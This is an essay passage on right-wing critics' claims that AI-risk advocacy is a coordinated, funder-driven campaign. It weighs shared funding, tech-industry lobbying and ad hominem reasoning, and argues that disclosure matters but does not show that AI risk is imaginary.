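Most of the connections that critics on the right describe are real, but their claims about what the connections mean are much less reliable. Michael told Fox News that there was "no doubt" of a coordinated campaign to scare people. Weiss-Blatt's map shows common funders and a common vocabulary, but neither proves coordination. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* claims that effective altruism was always devoted to AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with GiveWell's 2012 decision not to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors.

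Shared funding can affect how reliable a group's judgement is, but the administration and its allies have interests too. Palantir sells AI software to the military, Sacks invests in technology companies, and Forlini reports that the administration fears a slowdown could sink the stock market. Goldman's advice to look for bias on both sides applies here.

The complaint about shrimp concerns priorities. Rejecting the movement's views on animals gives a voter a reason to want public money spent differently, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are easier to control.

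Lawmakers should still know who pays the people advising them. Suppose ten advisers tell a senator that AI developers should need a licence, and she then learns that one foundation pays eight of them. She should count those eight as fewer than eight independent opinions, and ask whether the foundation chose them because they already agreed with it. The same rule should apply to everyone who lobbies her. Lazzaro notes that five of the largest technology companies, including Amazon and Google, spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

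Disclosure helps the senator decide how much weight to give this advice, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. Anyone who infers from the advisers' connections that takeover is a hoax is making an ad hominem argument. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of who funds METR, so she would still have to consider it even if she ignored all ten advisers.

Trump also made what looks like an argument from track record. Mother Jones quotes him as saying that the people who warn about AI are "the same people" who warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax. Climate change is real, so warnings about it don't amount to a history of false alarms, which would be a fair reason to doubt someone's next warning. Crary had also attacked longtermists for worrying too little about climate change.
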